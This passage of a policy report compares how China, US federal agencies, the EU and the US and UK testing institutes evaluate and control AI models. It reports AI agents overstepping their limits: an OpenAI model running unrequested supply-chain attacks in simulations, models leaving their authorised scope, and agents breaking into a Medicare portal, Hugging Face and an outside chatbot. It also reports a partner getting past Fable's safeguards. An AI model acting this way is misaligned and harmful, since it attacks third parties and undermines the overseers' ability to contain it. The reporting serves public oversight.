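The provider can run the assessment itself, and regulators and outside testing firms can use the same methods. Many of the instructions suit an outside inspector, who would review records, interview the person responsible for intellectual property and type questions into the live service. The standard doesn't specify which of the provider's results the regulator must retest, or whose questions it must use. This gap is important because officials who reuse the provider's question bank will detect false reporting but not that the questions are too easy.

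The standard also encourages providers to improve their models with a bank of risky questions and then test again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but a provider that uses the same questions for training and for the final score will get a misleadingly high result. Suppose training raises the score on the provider's own questions from 85 to 95 per cent, and the score on unseen questions only from 85 to 87. The model would pass the provider's test but probably fail the regulator's if the regulator had written new questions.

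*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an earlier Chinese technical document in ETO AGORA's database of AI policies, already defined the pass rate as the share of samples free of 31 listed risks. It dates from February 2024, so providers have had plenty of time to prepare. A stable list helps companies plan, but also lets them train their models for exactly these risks.

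Providers must repeat the assessment in-house after important model updates, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of one-off tests. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

### The American rule for "high-impact" AI

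The main American rule applies to AI that the government itself uses. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set minimum practices for federal agencies. Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued it as memorandum M-25-21.

AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things like civil rights, access to public services, health or critical infrastructure. It can be high-impact even if a human is involved in the decision. Canada's benefits software would almost certainly count as high-impact if an American agency let it approve claims by itself. If it only gave an officer a score to consider, the agency would have to judge how much the officer relied on the score.

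OMB presumes that certain kinds of use are high-impact. An agency can rule one of them out, but an official has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. For the uses that remain, the agency must do seven things:

- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects the results expected in real use;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor performance and harm after launch;
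- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

An agency that rents a model and can't inspect it may test the model by sending it questions and observing the answers, or may give the vendor test data and receive the results. The first method gives better evidence, because a vendor that has the test data can prepare for the test.

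The impact assessment covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system has to review the assessment, and their comments go to the official who accepts the risk by signing. This review makes the process stronger than a self-assessment by the project team alone, but the reviewer works for the same agency, and the official can presumably sign despite the reviewer's objections.

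M-25-21 sets no minimum accuracy or maximum error rate, and leaves the agency to decide what "appropriate level" of performance high-impact AI must meet. If the AI performs below that level, the agency needs a plan to suspend it until the problem is fixed. The agency must stop using the AI if it can't properly mitigate the risk, and must also discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't follow the minimum practices. In effect, it is easier to stop a system over a missing document than over a bad test result, because anybody can see that a document is missing.

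### Pilots and waivers

M-25-21 exempts small, short pilots from its minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. The exemption makes sense because an agency can learn things from a pilot that it can't learn in a laboratory. But an agency could keep extending a pilot, because M-25-21 limits scale and duration without giving a number for either.

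The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if the officer concludes in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary.

Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires.

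Any waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting rules should still apply when DHS waives one of the seven practices. Bowman's objection is strongest for bans that exist only in the DHS directive, because the official who can lift such a ban works for the department that may want to break it.

### What agencies reported after the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven practices in place or stop the AI uses that did not follow them. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

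| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | One high-impact use; any use that fell short paused or discontinued |
| State | One high-impact use retired; no information on appeals for the other two |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails; its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete |
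| Environmental Protection Agency | One use relabelled as not high-impact; another deployed without meeting every requirement |
| Energy | Two uses relabelled as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply and no updated inventory |

The rule had some effect, since agencies withdrew several systems around the deadline. But the reports don't show whether any of those systems had failed a test. An agency may have retired a tool because nobody used it, or moved it back to pre-deployment to finish the paperwork. NASA's case also shows why a statement of compliance needs checking against the published record.

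FedScoop found only one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it may not have needed a waiver, because it had classified the tool as not high-impact.

Agencies have avoided the rules much more often through classification. They disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, of which GovExec (2026), a news outlet for federal managers, counted 445 as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. These totals include pilots and uses that agencies had retired or not yet deployed, which helps to explain why Veterans Affairs later reported only 90 in operation. High-impact uses made up 12 per cent of the total. In 2024, about 16 per cent were in the equivalent categories, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

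Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB's categories presumed they were. If all of these had counted, the total would have been 555, so agencies' own judgement exempted about a fifth from the seven practices. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, found that many agencies had argued the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She considers that definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to determine.

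Friedler's test would cover more harmful systems, but also many harmless ones, such as a program that sorts an officer's incoming mail. OMB can reasonably want agencies to concentrate on the uses that matter most. But people often follow a computer's recommendation without much thought, so an agency can't tell from an organisation chart how much a score influences its staff. It could find out by comparing officers' decisions on the same applications with and without the score. If they reject 10 per cent of applicants without the score and 18 per cent with it, the score affects their decisions, whatever its official role.

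More agencies may adopt the narrow reading. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel agency told other agencies in August that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is likely to fall outside the stricter category. OMB's definition includes effects on access to employment, so the argument again depends on how much the AI contributes to the decision.

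### Testing before the government buys

An agency can also stop a system by not buying it. On 18 March 2026 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, announced an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on assessing AI before deployment and tools for agencies to measure its performance afterwards. The work supports USAi, a GSA platform where federal staff can try out and use models from different companies. MeriTalk reported that the centre will choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests.

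Testing models in real federal work could fill a gap in the centre's published comparisons. For example, an agency that wants to use a model to summarise benefit claims needs to know how often it omits a medical condition.

The agreement has no announced pass mark and doesn't oblige an agency to reject a model that does badly. GSA says the aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. Speed and security may conflict when a popular model gets a poor result, and the centre can only advise.

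Contracts could give test results more force by making payment depend on a certain error rate, so that the supplier has a legal reason to meet it. GSA issued a long-awaited clause for AI purchases around the end of September 2026. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some people who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

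### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models cover those with *systemic risk*, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate others. Training compute is a rough guide to danger, but officials can check it without first agreeing on how to measure danger directly.

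Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not set a score that a model must reach. Under the voluntary code of practice, a provider defines its own risk levels and criteria for acceptable risk, then explains its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

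The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if they are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider must give access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include the source code. UK AISI and the American centre must negotiate for such access.

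The Commission can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Fines can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation.

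OpenAI's reports on the German wiki and Hugging Face incidents gave the AI Office an early reason to consider using these powers. Receiving a report is a much smaller step than testing or restricting the model. The value of the new powers will depend on whether the Commission has enough skilled testers to act before the model is obsolete.

The Act also has separate rules for high-risk systems, which would cover the benefits software because it helps decide who gets public assistance. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Once the rules apply, a provider will have to show that its system is appropriately accurate and robust, usually through its own assessment. National authorities will be able to order a dangerous system off the market.

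### A fixed pass mark or case-by-case judgement

The main advantage of a fixed pass mark is that everyone knows what counts as failure. A Chinese provider whose model scores 87 per cent can't argue that the result is appropriate in the circumstances, and an official can't approve it without breaking a written rule. A pass mark also protects companies from arbitrary decisions, because a provider that scores 93 per cent can cite that score to contest a refusal, at least where an independent court can hear the case.

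A fixed limit, however, does not account for how the agency performs without the system. Suppose benefits staff wrongly reject 6 per cent of eligible applicants, the new software wrongly rejects 4 per cent, and the limit is 3 per cent. The software fails, so the agency wrongly rejects 200 more people per 10,000 eligible applicants than it would have with the software. An official with discretion could approve the software and demand improvements. M-25-21 supports this reasoning, because its impact assessment compares the AI with the agency's existing process.

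The same discretion would let an official use the agency's backlog as a reason to approve software that wrongly rejects 8 per cent. A rejected applicant would find that decision hard to challenge, since no rule prohibits an error rate of 8 per cent.

The usual objection to pass marks is that they encourage teaching to the test, and the Chinese system is open to this objection. Case-by-case judgement has an equivalent problem, because agencies can learn what to write to avoid the rule. American agencies may have correctly classified all 110 uses they ruled out, but outsiders have no score with which to check. A regulator can make teaching to the test much harder by using held-out questions, but it is more difficult to stop agencies from learning to write persuasive explanations.

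Fixed thresholds work best for common harms that testers can count, such as wrongly rejected claims, and work poorly for rare, severe ones. For example, a rule that a model may help with a biological weapon in at most one case in a million would be impossible to enforce by testing, because showing that a model complied would take about 3 million independent trials without a failure. For such dangers, the Commission's power to act on a well-supported concern is more practical than a fixed threshold.

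A government could combine fixed limits with official discretion by requiring an official to justify deployment when a test result exceeds a set limit. For example, if benefits software wrongly rejected more than 3 per cent of eligible applicants in an independent test, the agency could still use it, but only after a senior official outside the project had published the software's error rate, the error rate of existing staff and a date for retesting. The agency would keep its flexibility, and applicants could dispute a specific figure. India could include such a threshold in the risk framework its officials are drafting.

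## Voluntary testing before release

The European Commission can order a developer to hand over a model for testing, but the American and British institutes have to ask for access. The institutes can't stop a release if the developer refuses or if the model does badly. They can only report what they find to the developer, the rest of their government or the public, so the effect of a test depends on how those groups respond.

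### What developers hand over

The American centre signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities.

Under these agreements, the centre tests models before the public can use them and can test them again afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part. For example, a specialist who knows of unpublished weaknesses in the power grid could check whether a model finds them.

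By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of models that developers had still not released, which is good evidence that the centre does get early access. It is harder to tell what the tests achieved, because NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples, and the centre had published only a handful of reports by then.

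UK AISI also relies on agreements. OpenAI's 2025 account of its work with both institutes is one of the more specific descriptions of the terms. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and access to its internal safety monitors' reasoning. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. It has since tested several models with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, and it publishes some of its results. But developers can decline to share their next model, so testers who want continued access have some reason to avoid offending them.

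The time available determines which tests are possible. A run of UK AISI's hardest network simulation took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours, so 12 consecutive runs would take a little over a week. NIST's ARIA pilot, which needed human testers and annotators, took 13 months from first test to report. Short access before release therefore suits automated tests, particularly of cyber skills, and leaves almost no time for a trial of whether a model helps novices.

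### The order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a second route for testing before release, with different agencies in charge. It gave them 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides which models are covered.

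The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although people often describe them as a period before public release. If a company hands over a model on 1 March and the government uses all 30 days, partners get it on 31 March and the public perhaps some weeks later. Officials may therefore have the model for much longer than 30 days before the public launch, but other organisations will also have it for part of that time.

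*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the order with a draft that the administration rejected in May. The draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. A small trial with human participants might have been possible in 90 days, but almost certainly isn't in the order's 30.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The order also gives NIST a minor role. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. A month earlier, NIST had described its centre as the industry's primary point of contact for testing.

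A developer would find it hard to dispute a result based on a classified threshold. Suppose the benchmark had 100 independent tasks and the threshold were 50. A model that solves 45 per cent of such tasks on average would still reach 50 about 18 per cent of the time, and a model that solves 55 per cent would fall short about 13 per cent of the time. A developer whose model narrowly reached the threshold could reasonably ask for a second run, but to justify the request it would need to know the number of tasks and the score. The agencies may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn these details.

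This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release, so a developer can legally decline to take part. However, the order leaves the government's other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Two interventions in June

On 12 June the department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that make it suitable for the public. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), no foreign person could use either model without an export licence, even inside the United States. The rule applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for its customers.

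*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the government acted after a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon said this gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. On 26 June, Anthropic announced that the government had let it give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

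OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June it said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). About 20 partners took part in the preview, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). By 8 July, after weeks of government testing, the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release.

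The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which summarises reporting by The Information, suggests that this was not entirely voluntary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access to the preview customer by customer. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly phoned him to warn against going ahead without approval from more agencies. Altman said publicly that extensive testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

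Legally, officials made a request and OpenAI agreed to it, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce cut off a competitor's customers. A company that expects the same treatment if it refuses has little choice, even if no official threatens it. Lutnick's wording also made the process sound less voluntary. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, four weeks after the president had ruled out using the order to create an approval system.

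Neither case shows that a government test found something dangerous. A business partner reported the weakness in Fable. According to The Decoder's summary, Anthropic had worked with the government to look for flaws before the launch, and officials did not object when it announced its plans. If that is right, the government either missed the weakness in its review or considered it acceptable, and officials changed their minds within weeks.

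The only detailed public results for GPT-5.6 from this period are OpenAI's own. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports that the strongest version could find flaws in two web browsers and build parts of an attack, but did not assemble a complete, working one by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The agencies may have had worrying results of their own, or may just have wanted more time.

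### The framework and the withheld records

The agencies met their deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed in early August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In September CBS News reported that nobody had to publish the test results or reveal which companies took part.

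According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Their absence weakens the safety case for the framework and also puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix it or switch it off if testers find a fault after release.

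Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework and related records on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without legislation or outside oversight (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A White House spokesperson said of unclassified material, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

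In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small website, describes the index that the government had to supply:

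| Withheld records | Number | Pages | Dates | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 1 | 7 | 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity information law; internal deliberation or legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 1 | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| Messages that tell AI companies which partners may have early access | 28 | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

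The national security exemption applies only to properly classified records. Officials may have classified all or part of the framework after August, or the earlier reports that it was unclassified may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's grounds are valid.

The 28 messages are the most informative entry, even though nobody outside the government and the companies can read them. They confirm from the government's side that officials were clearing individual partners. The earliest is dated the day before OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 preview, and the framework was not finished for another five weeks. The government also says that the names came from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. This suggests that companies proposed their customers and officials approved them, which is less intrusive than officials choosing the customers but still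 gives officials a veto.

### How OpenAI released one Astra model and shelved the next

GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the finished framework. The public record allows this order of events:

- 7 August: OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, as Reuters reported.
- 1 September: in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.
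- 3 September: OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.
- 10 September: CBS News reported that, according to Altman, OpenAI had submitted Astra for the government's review, which he called "productive".
- 28 September: UK AISI published its finding that a pre-release version had carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulations.
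- 1 December: UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both solved its hardest simulated network.

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic had access to Astra, but the American agencies have not published the dates or results of their tests. OpenAI itself made the finding it treated as decisive, using its own framework. Government testers may have contributed to that finding or to the restrictions that followed, but the description "productive" does not show that they did, because it could also fit a review that approved the release without changes.

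UK AISI's September publication came 25 days after the release began. The institute found that a plainer instruction about what was out of scope greatly reduced the attacks, which would have been useful advice for any organisation that started using Astra in early September. OpenAI may have known earlier, because testers normally share findings with the developer first, but its customers had to wait for the publication.

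On the day of that publication, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. UK AISI had found a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

The fault may have been worse in the newer model. OpenAI may also have become more cautious after an agent in one of its training runs reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, or it may have taken the British findings into account. The public evidence doesn't show which of these explanations apply. The company based this decision on its own tests, so it can reverse it.

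| Model | What the developer says | What officials say |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic: the order rested on a misunderstanding about a simple weakness | Commerce: the models posed a risk of diversion; it later said it had approved Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI: it limited the launch at the government's request; the model was below Critical | White House: it works with developers on "shared approaches"; no test results |
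| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: the model reached Critical; the government's review was productive | United States: no test results. UK AISI: unrequested attacks in simulations (published in September) and success on its hardest simulated network (published in December) |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Reportedly unreliable at staying within its authorised scope in OpenAI's own tests | No public finding |

Government action has changed releases. A request delayed GPT-5.6, and an export order cut off users' access to two Anthropic models. After the American centre's experts found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI also said it fixed them within one business day. But no agency in these cases has published a test result and said that the result led it to delay a release. A finding may have led to a delay in private, but outsiders cannot check.

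### What the American centre still publishes

The American centre continued to publish after June 2026, although some reports say it stopped. In July it published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, its assessment of Kimi K3. In late October Scale AI published DualChem, which it developed with the centre. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, the centre asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people.

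ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular systems had stopped. Both July assessments were of Chinese models and included American models only for comparison. ABC's account is consistent with the published record if the centre kept issuing guidance but published no new assessment of a particular model after July.

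The centre's access agreements may explain part of this pattern. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without a confidentiality agreement. An American developer that shares an unreleased model will usually want confidentiality, so the public learns most about the models that the agreements don't cover.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is small for the work. At two evaluations a month, it would allow roughly $400,000 for each if the centre spent nothing on guidance, standards or building new tests.

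Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think direct contact with the president's staff could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, in which case the centre might produce better evidence but fewer people might believe it.

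The dispute between Anthropic and the government shows why a testing centre's independence matters. In March the defence secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. A federal judge later paused the designation. Many people would wonder whether a centre that reports to the White House was retaliating if it found a serious fault in an Anthropic model, or showing favouritism if it cleared a competitor's. The centre could answer these suspicions much more easily if it published its methods and results.

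### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

The best argument for secrecy is that some results are dangerous to publish. Readers could learn how to break into a network from a report that explains exactly how a model did it. Test questions also lose their value once developers can train on them, which is why Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues in FedScoop that governments need their own tests.

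Companies also have legitimate secrets, such as unreleased products and customer lists. In a voluntary programme they can protect these by refusing to take part. If a developer expects every embarrassing result to appear in the press, it may share a weaker version of its model, or share the model later. The government might then have less accurate information about the most dangerous capabilities.

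Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an evaluation should give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, and that a secret test doesn't provide one because independent researchers can't repeat it or check whether its assumptions are sound. The article accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but says there is no good reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

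Jake Taylor, who says he established the American centre and now runs an AI company, also wants safety benchmarks to be public and interpretable (Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Publishing all the questions would create the problem Fenkell describes. A government could avoid most of this problem by publishing the method, the results and a sample of retired questions, while keeping the current questions private.

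Partial publication can mislead people if they don't know the policy behind it. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and an agency publishes 80 per cent of its clean results but only 20 per cent of its bad ones, because developers object to the rest. Among the models with no published result, the share with a serious fault is

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 per cent.

A buyer who knew the policy would treat silence as a warning, but other buyers would assume the usual 20 per cent. If the agency never publishes anything, silence carries no information and the estimate stays at 20 per cent. An agency can avoid this problem and still protect hazardous details by publishing a short notice for every test, whatever the result.

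Such a notice could give the exact version of the model, the dates, the safeguards testers had switched off, the number of attempts, whether the model crossed the threshold, and what the developer changed. None of this would help an attacker much. The agency could wait until launch to publish notices about unreleased models.

UK AISI's work suggests that developers would tolerate the publication of unflattering results. In September, UK AISI published detailed and unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra, and two months later it published results for both that model and GPT-6.2 Astra. This is weak evidence because it covers one developer over two months, and OpenAI's public promises about outside testing gave it a reason not to withdraw. Still, the fear that any publication will end access looks exaggerated, and officials who rely on it should be able to name a developer that has refused access.

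### The September accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

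An external auditor could usefully check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but that is different from testing a model. A company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model because its threshold for treating a model as dangerous was too high.

Outside evaluators embedded in a company could follow training runs, internal uses and near misses, which government testers do not see if the developer gives them only a nearly finished model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

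OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face during internal evaluations, so testing the final product would have come too late to prevent either break-in. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI might have questioned the decision to continue after the first warning signs in June.

Companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop working with them. An evaluator that depends on a company for access, and perhaps for fees, has more reason to soften its criticism than a government tester with its own budget. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what role is left for government testing if the largest developers set up their own evaluators.

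Government testers could still do work that embedded evaluators can't. They can use classified knowledge, give competing companies' models the same test, and tell other agencies about a danger without asking the developer. They could also check the embedded evaluators' work by searching the same model separately and using the overlap between the two lists of flaws to estimate how many both teams missed. This would require an agreement that gives the government testers the embedded team's full list of findings, and neither team should see the other's list until both have finished.
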